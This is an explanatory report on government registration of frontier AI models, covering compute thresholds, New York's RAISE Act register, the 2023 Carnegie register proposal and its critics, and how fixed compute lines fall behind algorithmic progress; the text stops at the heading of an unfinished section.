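# Government Registration of Frontier AI Models: The Registrar, the Standards It Relies On and the Staff It Needs

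## What it means to register a frontier AI model

Registering a frontier AI model means giving a public agency certain facts about the model, or about the company that builds it, to keep in an official database. The database is the register (many American writers say "registry"), the agency is the registrar, and what the developer submits is the filing. Governments keep registers of companies, medicines, pesticides and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but registers for the most capable AI systems are much newer. Detailed proposals date from 2023, and New York's financial regulator is now taking filings ahead of a 1 January 2027 deadline, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

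### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, able to write, program and reason across many subjects, that sits at or near the highest capability of its time. "Frontier" describes a relative position, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model*, so models drop off the frontier as better ones appear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. This definition would be awkward in a statute, because a developer would need its rivals' test scores to work out its own legal duties, and those duties could change every few months.

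Lawmakers have mostly preferred to count training compute. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. During training a computer feeds text through the model, compares the model's guess at the next fragment of a word with the fragment that really comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly. It works through trillions of fragments this way, and every pass takes multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total of those operations, written in FLOP, for floating-point operations. (The similar-looking FLOPS usually means operations per second, the speed of a machine.)

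As a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text. Suppose an imaginary company, Alder, trains a model called Kestrel with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion fragments of text. The estimate is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is just above the threshold of 10^26 in California and New York law and twelve times the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

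Alder can estimate that figure before training starts, which is much of the appeal of using it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that outsiders such as cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing the customer's trade secrets, and that more compute generally means higher costs, so a threshold can spare small firms. Compute is still an imperfect proxy for risk, because a threshold covers some models that pose little danger and may miss others that pose a good deal.

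### What governments can see

AI companies already have most of the facts a register would hold. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, wrote that policymakers' knowledge of generative models was "entirely a function of what the relevant companies have chosen to disclose", and that the companies could only guess at what their competitors had. Laws have since narrowed this gap. Developers must notify the EU within two weeks of crossing its compute threshold, and California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework (their own account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risk) and to report critical incidents. Beyond such requirements, companies still choose what to disclose.

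Developers keep much information about their models private. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and remarked that laboratories "rarely share this kind of data". The charts included three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above the company's best public one. In the same report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

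Outside observers often misjudged the size of the training runs and could not reliably tell what the newer models could do. Even now they have only one company's account of itself, based on measures it chose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

### What an ordinary register does

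Company registration is the simplest case. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a detailed design for a register of AI models, explains that a company must name an agent to accept service of process, the formal delivery of papers that starts a lawsuit or an enforcement action. Anyone the company harms then has somebody to sue, and anyone about to do business with it can check that it exists, but the registrar does not judge whether the business is any good.

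Medical device registration covers products as well as companies. A manufacturer that wants to sell a device in the United States registers with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and lists the device. A separate FDA database holds identifiers, names, models and versions, so that the agency can track a device throughout its life. If a hospital finds that an infusion pump gives the wrong dose, staff can use the number on the casing to identify the maker, the FDA already has the maker's address, and other hospitals can check whether they own the same version.

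In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) opposed most registration schemes but accepted that a city might list its taxi drivers, give each a number and make them display it in the cab. A robbery victim would then need to remember only the number. Such a list makes drivers traceable without requiring them to prove that they can drive.

### Four levels of state involvement

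Friedman distinguished registration from certification and licensing. Registration is open to anyone willing to sign the list. Under certification, the state vouches for someone's skill but lets uncertified people work, while under licensing, only people with a license may work. AI policy needs a finer division, because a good deal of reporting and testing goes beyond signing a list but stops short of needing a permit.

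| Level | What happens | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer tells the agency who it is and, in some schemes, which models it has | Record the facts, publish some of them, pursue missing or false filings |
| Reporting | The developer sends in the results of its own tests and gives notice of incidents | Read, compare, ask questions, warn others |
| Evaluation | Government staff or an outside body test the model or its safeguards | Form a view that does not rest on the developer's word |
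| Licensing | The developer applies for permission to build or release the model | Grant, attach conditions, refuse, withdraw |

Suppose a developer called Alder is about to release a model called Kestrel. If the law requires only registration, Alder files a form with its legal name, address, owners and a contact person, and perhaps Kestrel's size and training compute. The registrar checks that the form is complete and adds an entry, without assessing how careful Alder is.

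Reporting gives the state information that Alder has learned about Kestrel. Before release, Alder's staff test whether the model gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and Alder sends the results to the agency. Some months later, Kestrel contributes to an accident that legally counts as a critical safety incident. New York would give Alder 72 hours to report it, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*; California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. The state now knows much more, but all of this information has come through Alder, which chose and ran the tests.

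At the evaluation level, someone other than the developer tests the model. Two government bodies, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, already test frontier models before release, though by agreement with the developers, according to Rijo. A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act, the law behind the state's register, would go further and require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If Alder reports that Kestrel's safeguards held and outside testers then break them in ten minutes, the state learns of a weakness that no filing would have revealed. Alder may still release the model unless some other rule forbids it.

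Only licensing gives the agency a veto. Alder applies and waits for a decision, and the agency may refuse or require it to repair the safeguards first. The agency can also revoke its permission later. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford policy brief, points out that such a system needs a dedicated agency, clear criteria for who qualifies and standards for testing before release, all of which would take months or years to establish. A registrar needs less, since it never has to decide whether Kestrel is safe enough.

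Some schemes called registration work more like licensing, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. The two are easy to confuse partly because registration, like licensing, usually has to come before the activity. A company generally may not sell securities to the American public without registering them, and from January a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing. The better test is whether the agency can reject a complete and truthful filing. The statute behind New York's register, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), lists no ground for doing so.

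Registration can also resemble licensing if filing is so expensive that few developers can afford it, because the cost keeps the others out much as a licence requirement would. Penalties can also make the two similar. Hadfield and colleagues would ban the use of unregistered models and strike from the register any developer that files deceptively. A registrar with both powers would have something close to the power to revoke a licence, though only against developers that mislead it.

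A single system can also apply several levels of oversight. Every maker of medical devices registers with the FDA and reports deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Makers of the lowest-risk devices face little more than general rules beyond that, but for riskier devices the FDA can inspect the factory and withhold approval.

### What the register lists and who can read it

New York's register lists companies. A large frontier developer must give its names and addresses, its significant owners and three contacts, one of whom is responsible for receiving official inquiries. It renews the filing every two years, or sooner if the facts change. A register like this is short and fairly easy to keep current, and it gives officials someone to call in an emergency, but it does not show how many frontier models each company has.

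A register of models would show that, but it would raise harder questions about what counts as a model. Alder might release a faster Kestrel in March and a version with extra medical training in May, and the registrar would need a rule for whether each is a new model. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group related models into families, update the details of only the most capable ones, and confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The entries would cover each model's parameters, compute, training data, broad design and security, and the results of any tests the developer has run. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it publicly, so a model that a company keeps to itself, as Anthropic has kept its three, need not appear.

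Older registers often combine the two approaches. Under American securities law, companies register both themselves and the classes of securities they issue. People who act for foreign principals register with the Department of Justice and then file copies of the material they distribute.

A government must separately decide who can read the register. The International Atomic Energy Agency's database of nuclear material is close to fully confidential, because a public list of quantities and locations would help thieves. Many registers publish some information and withhold the rest. The FDA publishes basic facts about approved drugs but withholds proprietary trial data, and New York will publish the names of developers that have filed but not their contacts' details. McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything about a model confidential while letting anyone check whether it is on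 the register. They argue that rivals could copy a training method and that test results might show a criminal which model to misuse and how. However, confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from catching mistakes in the entries.

### Standards, frameworks and legal rules

The entries in a register are comparable only if developers mean the same thing by the same words. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that it took a separate social media message to establish that Anthropic's compute figure included the later stages of training as well as the first. If Kestrel's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP covers only the first stage and a rival's figure covers all stages, a registrar who compares them will either rank the two models wrongly or be unable to rank them.

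A technical standard can settle such matters. It is a published specification of how to measure, build or manage something, such as a method of counting training compute. A standards body is an organisation in which experts from industry, government and universities negotiate, approve and revise standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the best known. With the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), it publishes ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. McKernon and colleagues suggest this standard as a model for protecting the register. In the United States, a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of the standards work.

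A risk-management framework sets out a general method for finding, measuring and reducing risks, but leaves the organisation to decide which risks matter and how much risk is too much. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a common reference in the United States. Developers' own safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are narrower, because each is one company's plan, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities that the company has set itself.

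A voluntary standard is not legally binding. Alder can adopt ISO/IEC 27001 and later drop it, losing at most a certificate and some customers. Once a statute or a regulator requires compliance, the same standard has legal force, and Alder can be fined for departing from it. Law can also impose a duty without specifying a standard. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them in line with the state of the art, but does not itself name a standard that defines it.

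A register can rely less on standards than either of these. McKernon and colleagues would set no mandatory standards for theirs but would have developers describe their existing security measures. Alder could lawfully answer that it follows no recognised standard, though it would risk a penalty for falsely claiming to follow one.

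## The case for a public register and the objections to it

A register that sets no safety standard and grants no permission needs some other justification. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly gave the fullest early one in a Carnegie Endowment commentary in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hadfield, then a law professor at the University of Toronto, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was then president of Carnegie, and O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

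### The 2023 proposal

Under their scheme, each country would set a registration threshold based on a model's size (parameters or training compute) and capabilities. The threshold would be just above GPT-4, so the register would be almost empty at first and fill up as the next generation of models arrived. Hadfield (2026) later explained in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the threshold was meant to mark the limit of what the state knew, whether or not models became dangerous at that point, and that she expected it to move.

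A developer with a model above the threshold would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the registrar in confidence, without handing over the model or the data. An inadequate or deceptive filing would lead at least to removal from the register. The ban on unregistered models above the threshold would apply to customers as well as developers.

The developer would have no further duties for the time being, such as running particular tests or meeting a minimum level of safety. Hadfield and colleagues reasoned that the law already prohibits many of the worst uses of these models. They also thought that existing American laws on exports and sensitive information might let the government start without a new statute. The EU's draft AI Act, by contrast, would have put details of such models in a public database and imposed further duties.

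The argument for the scheme runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments cannot see who is building the most capable models or what those models can do, so they cannot tell which rules they need.
2. Filing costs little, because developers already have the facts.
3. Running the register gives the state a core of people who understand the technology.
4. A simple duty to file separates companies that are willing to follow rules from those that are not, and the unwilling ones deserve a closer look.

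Hadfield and colleagues also made an argument from democratic legitimacy. They wrote that executives who answer to shareholders should not be the only people with the information needed to make decisions about such a consequential technology. One can accept that and still doubt that a register is the remedy, so the case for a register depends mostly on the four practical premises.

### How far the premises hold

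Hadfield's 2026 paper explains more carefully why governments lack visibility into frontier models. A car regulator can buy a car, take it apart and crash it, and can use published physics to predict what will happen. By contrast, the methods used to build a frontier model are trade secrets, no theory predicts what a larger model will do, and university researchers cannot afford to build a copy. Hadfield borrows the word "legibility" from James Scott, who used it for a state's ability to know the people and property it governs. States used land maps and compulsory surnames for this purpose long before they registered companies.

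A register would not necessarily fill this gap. In March 2026 the law professor Michael Geist told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a minister should not have to meet OpenAI's executives to learn the company's policy on banning users or reporting them to the police. The issue had arisen over the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A confidential file of parameter counts and training data would not have helped the minister, and Geist asked for a law that makes such policies public (*Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, 2026). The Carnegie scheme would also miss models that a company never deploys.

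Filing takes little work as long as the register asks only for what developers already know. That limits what officials can learn, because a developer that has never tested its model for biological misuse has no result to report. Hadfield answers that a duty to file would at least push companies to keep better track of what they build.

The larger burden may fall on the state. A register may be cheap to set up, but it is harder to keep accurate. As Guha and colleagues point out, some claims in a filing can be checked only through an in-depth audit, and a registrar may have neither the authority nor the staff for one. They give the example of clinical trials, whose sponsors must record results in a federal database or risk fines of thousands of dollars a day. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules, yet officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health avoided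 punishing anyone.

On expertise, Hadfield hopes the register will be the "seed crystal" for any agencies that later prove necessary. Analysts who read every developer's filings could make comparisons that nobody inside a single company can. But from the start the office would need staff who understand the filings, because merely checking that they are complete would teach it little about AI. Governments can also build expertise without a register, as the American and British testing bodies do through voluntary agreements with developers.

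The sorting argument is the weakest of the four as it stands, because evaders do not appear on the register. Hadfield and colleagues expected most or all compliance to come from people who mean no harm, and thought the requirement could help reveal those who try to evade it. But suppose Alder registers its model Kestrel, while a second imaginary company, Birch, trains a comparable model and files nothing. From the register alone, the registrar cannot tell Birch from a company that has never trained a large model.

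Birch's absence from the register becomes evidence only when combined with information from elsewhere. A cloud provider might report an enormous computing job, a customer might ask for a registration number, or an employee might disclose the model's existence. Officials can then use the register to rule out the developers that did file. Prosecutors have a fairly simple case to prove, because they must show that Birch's model was above the registration threshold but not that it was dangerous. Similarly, under American law, a foreign agent who wilfully fails to register can go to prison for up to five years, whether or not the unregistered work did any damage.

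Whether a company appears on the register is also an unreliable sign of its honesty, since an honest company may misjudge whether its model has to be registered and a dishonest one may file promptly, lie, and look respectable. Other companies will avoid the duty lawfully. Todd Bailey, a lawyer at Scale AI who testified in a personal capacity, gave Canadian MPs the example of dry counties in the American South, where liquor stores cluster just over the county line. He added that smaller models could do some of the same harm, or worse, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*. A duty to file does little to help detect evasion, though it makes evasion easier to punish once detected.

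### Four purposes and a larger package

Hadfield later co-authored the 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues, on which Cuéllar and O'Reilly also collaborated. The design gives a register four purposes, none of which is to sort honest developers from dishonest ones.

A register would help governments monitor frontier models. With records of each model's size, compute and training data, officials could forecast when models are likely to have large effects on society, and governments could share information quickly after a serious incident, much as they do for disease outbreaks. A register would also help officials enforce rules such as export controls or a ban on biological weapons work, because they would know which models to examine and whom to call. An early call might resolve a problem before heavier measures were needed.

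The third purpose is to support later regulation. A legislature could attach a rule to a class of registered models, for example by requiring stronger safeguards above some level of compute. Finally, McKernon and colleagues expect a register to build expertise, both among its own staff and in departments that do not work on AI but whose decisions it affects.

Monitoring could begin on the day the register opens, and so could staff training. The register would help with enforcement only if there were other laws to enforce, and it would serve as a basis for later rules only if a legislature wrote them, which may never happen. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a register could leak information, burden both developers and officials, and be inaccurate unless developers face consequences for ignoring it.

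Another proposal from July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), called for a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility, and some means of making developers comply with the standards. Its contributors included Hadfield and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although being named on the paper did not mean agreeing with all of it.

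In this package, filings help regulators decide what to regulate and how. The paper also recommends audits and whistleblower protection, which would give officials a way to learn about a company like Birch. The Carnegie proposal offers little help with that beyond the questions customers might ask. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified.

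Some prominent people wanted licences sooner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing scheme in May 2023. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, called for "a licensing regime", with security guarantees before companies deployed the most capable systems. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent oversight body and wanted developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to have to register with it. The Carnegie proposal was more modest than these, and much of the argument since has been about whether a register would remain modest.

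### Would registration lead to licensing?

One worry is that once the government has a list, an office to keep it and the power to remove names from it, requiring developers to meet conditions to stay on the list is a small further step. McKernon and colleagues addressed this worry, denying that their register was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation.

Much of the evidence that registration could lead to licensing comes from proponents of a register. The Carnegie commentary calls registration "an important foundational step" wherever the public wants a fuller licensing regime. A few months later, Hadfield (2023), in *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, told Canadian MPs that registration was "a key step in developing a licensing regime". McKernon and colleagues list licensing and mandatory off-switches among the things a register could make possible.

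The precedents are also ambiguous. Hadfield and colleagues cite laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens as a familiar example of registration. Anderljung and colleagues discuss the American programme for such laboratories as a form of licensing, because participants must also follow handling rules, assess their security and submit to inspections.

Hadfield's 2026 paper goes further than the original 2023 proposal, under which a developer would lose its registration for filing badly. She now suggests that the registrar could suspend a registration when it detects a serious enough risk, for example after one developer discloses a dangerous capability that its competitors have not yet tested for. Since buyers would have to check that a model is registered, a suspension would quickly stop its use. The registrar could therefore halt a model whose developer had filed completely and truthfully,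 which is very close to what a licensing authority does. The main difference is that the developer may go ahead without approval until the registrar objects.

Critics have substantial reasons for wanting to avoid licensing. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* points out that developers with full access to their own models cannot eliminate failures such as hallucination (confidently inventing facts), so it is unclear how a government programme could certify a model as safe. Approval would also impose costs that Anthropic or OpenAI can absorb but a start-up may not be able to. Economists were therefore less surprised than other people by Altman's request.

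McKernon and colleagues reply that licences suit mature industries, where people know which precautions work, and that AI safety testing is not yet mature enough. They would therefore keep licensing and mandatory standards out of the register and leave any licensing scheme to a separate, later decision. By then the state would have better evidence, which might show that it needed no licences.

That is a fair answer to the charge of introducing licensing by stealth. But a register could still make licensing easier to introduce, which its designers count as a benefit. Whether it is one depends on what one expects of future models and of the agency that would license them. A legislature can at least limit the registrar's power at the outset, as New York did by listing no ground for refusing a truthful filing. It could also give the register an expiry date and require periodic reviews, as the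 International Center for Law & Economics, a research group wary of new mandates, suggests for AI rules, so that legislators would have to reconsider the register in light of how it had changed.

### Small and open-weight developers

Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief based on the article by Guha and colleagues, warned that licensing could burden developers with few resources the most and leave the market to a handful of rich companies. It said many such concerns also apply to registration. Guha and colleagues report a similar pattern among US federal agencies. When the agencies had to publish inventories of the AI they used, the large ones complied more easily than the small ones.

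Supporters of a register usually reply that a high threshold spares small firms, because training a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars by Hadfield's figure. This argument is weaker if training becomes cheaper and the threshold stays the same. McKernon and colleagues concede that start-ups may one day have to register, and ask regulators not to overload them.

Another objection, in a small country, is that developers will go elsewhere. A witness before the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons made this point in June 2026, warning that Canada would participate less in AI with no gain in safety. The witness thought that rules like those of the American states would not unduly burden AI companies, which have to comply with those states' rules in their main market anyway.

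Open-weight models raise a different problem. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Hadfield wrote that such models fell below her threshold because they were much smaller than GPT-4. That assurance is now out of date, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

Registering the original model is no harder for an open-weight developer than for any other, but registration becomes harder when thousands of people adapt the model. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had more than 120,000 when Guha and colleagues were writing, and they feared that even a small share could overwhelm a registrar. Requiring only the original developer to file would eliminate most of these filings, but the registrar would know nothing about capabilities that others had added. Hadfield also leaves open whether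 a business that downloads a model for internal use should have to check its registration. Removing an open-weight model from the register would not delete copies from anyone's computer.

### Paperwork without safety

The complaint that a register produces little but paperwork came up publicly in Ottawa when Canada's Parliament was considering Bill C-27, which contained a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Hadfield asked the industry committee for a mandatory register, first in writing and then in person. Companies would tell the government what models they had built, how large the models were, what they knew of the models' capabilities, and what kinds of data they had used. She called this "a starting point" because governments did not have this information.

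On 7 February 2024 Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois MP, put the idea of a register to witnesses from the technology industry and suggested that they found it too complex. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services answered, "It's actually not effective," according to the record of the House of Commons of Canada. She argued that customers can find out whether a model suits a particular use only by testing it on their own data, and that a collection of registered models would not provide that information. She had said earlier that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars and that a company would probably want an outside audit as well.

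Foster and Hadfield were largely talking about different things. Garon had described a register in which companies evaluate risks and submit a plan to reduce them, which is much more than Hadfield had requested. Foster, whose company offers models to businesses, replied as a supplier whose customers want to know whether a product suits their needs. Hadfield's register was never meant to provide that information. Still, Foster's remark applies to any safety results in a filing, because a model may behave differently outside the developer's own tests. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so the committee never had to settle the matter.

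FREOPP's *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State* makes a related objection to California's disclosure rules and Colorado's impact assessments, arguing that they regulate AI as a category rather than target actual harms. It prefers narrow laws such as the federal Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent. A register would do even worse by that standard because it targets no particular harm.

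Hadfield would accept the description. She presents registration as legal infrastructure, and one of her examples is the identification number on every car. Like Friedman's taxi numbers, it makes a vehicle traceable but doesn't prevent accidents. The comparison supports a register only if people use its entries in a similar way. If no other law or agency uses the filings, the complaint about paperwork is correct.

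### Is a register aimed at the right harm?

The critique by Guha and colleagues is the hardest for proponents to dismiss, partly because Cuéllar is a co-author. Without rejecting registration outright, they ask whether complying with a rule is possible and whether it would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. They use "regulatory mismatch" for a rule that is badly matched to its harm, and "value conflict" for aims that no single rule can satisfy together.

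Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as their main example. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help with starting a pandemic, and the information they received alarmed the organisers. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They also cite a much smaller, specialised model that had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours. A register of large language models would not include that model, and controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more good than a register.

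The Wikipedia comparison used the chatbots of 2023, so it doesn't establish how much the models of late 2026 would help. The point about small specialised models is less dated. Anderljung and colleagues agree with it and would leave such models to more targeted rules.

Guha and colleagues also doubt that a registrar could tell which models belong on the list. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and a model that is harmless at registration may become more capable when somebody trains it further or connects it to other software. Size is easier to measure, but better methods can give small models abilities that once required large ones.

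Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Hadfield's threshold, because she never meant it to measure risk. She accepts that smaller models may need regulation, and says registration provides the basis for it. But if only large models are on the register, evidence about small ones will have to come from elsewhere.

Many of these disputes reflect a disagreement about how governments should act when they know little. The International Center for Law & Economics holds that regulation should correct a demonstrated market failure with a suitable tool, and only when the benefits exceed the costs. It stresses the value of waiting for better information. Hadfield values information just as highly, but she doubts that waiting will produce it. She notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are certain that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them,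 finds the idea ridiculous. Governments cannot determine who is right from the public evidence, and the companies hold most of the remaining evidence.

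## Which developers and models must register

The law has to specify which companies must file before a registrar can ask them for that evidence. The requirement can depend on the compute used to develop a model, the developer's revenue, the model's tested capabilities, or how the model compares with the largest or best one at the time. Frontier AI laws have so far relied on compute and revenue because a company can find both in its own records.

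Registers with other purposes use different criteria. According to McKernon and colleagues, China's register covers algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, and the EU's database of high-risk systems covers those intended for certain uses, such as policing or education. Neither criterion depends on how capable the underlying model is.

### The thresholds in force

The European Union classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as having "systemic risk", which gives their providers extra duties (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The European Commission can also give this classification to a model below the threshold, and a provider can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

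New York's threshold is ten times higher. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations stops developers from avoiding the threshold by using whole-number arithmetic. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely.

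Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer, but only large frontier developers must register. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. California uses the same compute and revenue figures but keeps no register. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

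Because the test is based on revenue, a laboratory with investors but no sales could train the largest model in the world and not have to register in New York. It would still have to publish a short report with each release and report critical safety incidents. A company whose sales pass $500 million during 2027 first counts as large in January 2028, by which time it may have released several models. A small subsidiary of a rich group doesn't get this delay, since the law adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. Accredited New York universities are exempt for academic research.

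### Estimating a model's compute

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of training text. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that each parameter performs when the model makes its guess. The other four or so go into working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards.

Suppose Alder trains its 500-billion-parameter model Kestrel on 30 trillion tokens instead of the 40 trillion assumed earlier. The estimated training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nine times the European threshold and 10% below the American one. Alder then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning to make Kestrel better at programming, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. New York and California count this later training as well as the original run,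 so Kestrel becomes a frontier model in both states.

New York's definition of a frontier developer covers one that "intends to use" enough compute, so Alder's status may change as soon as it commits to the extra training. A developer near the compute threshold can't tell whether the law applies until it decides how much reinforcement learning to do. It also needs technical standards that specify which operations count.

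For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters in use. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing component sends each token through a few of many specialised blocks, and the other blocks do no arithmetic for that token. If Kestrel still had 500 billion parameters but used only 50 billion for each token, its original training would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under even the European line. A law that set its threshold by total parameters would treat the two versions of Kestrel alike, although the one that uses all its parameters takes ten times as much compute to train.

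McKernon and colleagues would have used several measures together. In their example a developer would register a model that passed any one of these:

- 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- 10^14 tokens of training data
- 10^12 active parameters
- 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on data from hazardous fields such as biological sequences or cyberattacks, or shown to make dangerous work in those fields easier

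The fully active Kestrel is well below the data and size thresholds, and would have to register only because reinforcement learning raised its compute above the compute threshold. The lower threshold for hazardous fields, taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order, would cover some of the small specialised models that a register of large language models misses.

### How a fixed line ages

McKernon and colleagues proposed a registration threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which no existing model had reached when they published their design in September 2024. They chose it to cover the next generation of models, and warned that regulators would have to keep changing it because developers learn to get more out of the same compute.

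*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places the results of many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models that never took the same tests can be compared, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is also below the European threshold. A tenfold fall takes about 15 months. The sixfold figure is an average, and the compute needed for a particular skill may fall more quickly or more slowly.

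Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan, the Anthropic chief science officer who disclosed the figure, credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In a passage quoted by backslashN, Kaplan's article adds that "in many cases they used considerably less".

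So New York's definition of a frontier model excludes some models that were among the best in the world when they came out. The effect of this exclusion depends on the duty, because some duties apply to the developer and others to each model.

| Duty in New York | Who owes it | Effect if a model took less than 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Register and pay a share of the office's costs | Large frontier developers | None, as long as the developer has another model above the line in the state |
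| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | The framework need not cover the model |
| Publish a transparency report at release | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | No report required |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No report required for incidents involving only that model |
| Send in summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | The model falls outside the duty |

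Anthropic has not said which of its models exceeded 10^26. In a LessWrong reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, did and that several Opus models did not. If he is right, Anthropic must register because of the larger models, and Kaplan's disclosure does not affect that. New York would not, however, require a transparency report for the release of an Opus model below the threshold. The major developers publish such reports anyway, but the legislature passed the law partly because it found voluntary disclosure inconsistent.

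The more serious gap concerns a company with no model above the line. Suppose Birch, Alder's rival, trains ten models at 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, and the best of them matches Anthropic's best Opus. Birch has used 8 × 10^26 FLOP in total and may earn billions of dollars, but it isn't a frontier developer under New York's law, so it doesn't have to register with the state or report to it. Any company that copies Anthropic's more efficient methods will find it easier each year to build such a model below the line.

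### How many models will cross each line

Bigger budgets push more models over a fixed compute threshold, even though better methods let some capable models stay under it. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast with 90% probability for each range that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They also expected the number of models added each year to keep rising.

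Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, projected that about ten notable models would exceed 10^26 floating-point operations of training compute by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. It thinks such projections are likely to be too low once the most advanced models are well past a threshold, because fewer people document the ordinary models that then cross it. Kaplan's disclosure suggests the projections could instead be too high, because a forecast based on outsiders' inflated compute estimates will show models crossing the threshold too early.

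A register of companies is manageable even under the high forecasts. If fifteen developers account for 148 models, New York has fifteen filings to keep up to date. A registrar that lists models would have to process all 148, plus their updates, and might then want a higher threshold.

### Moving the line

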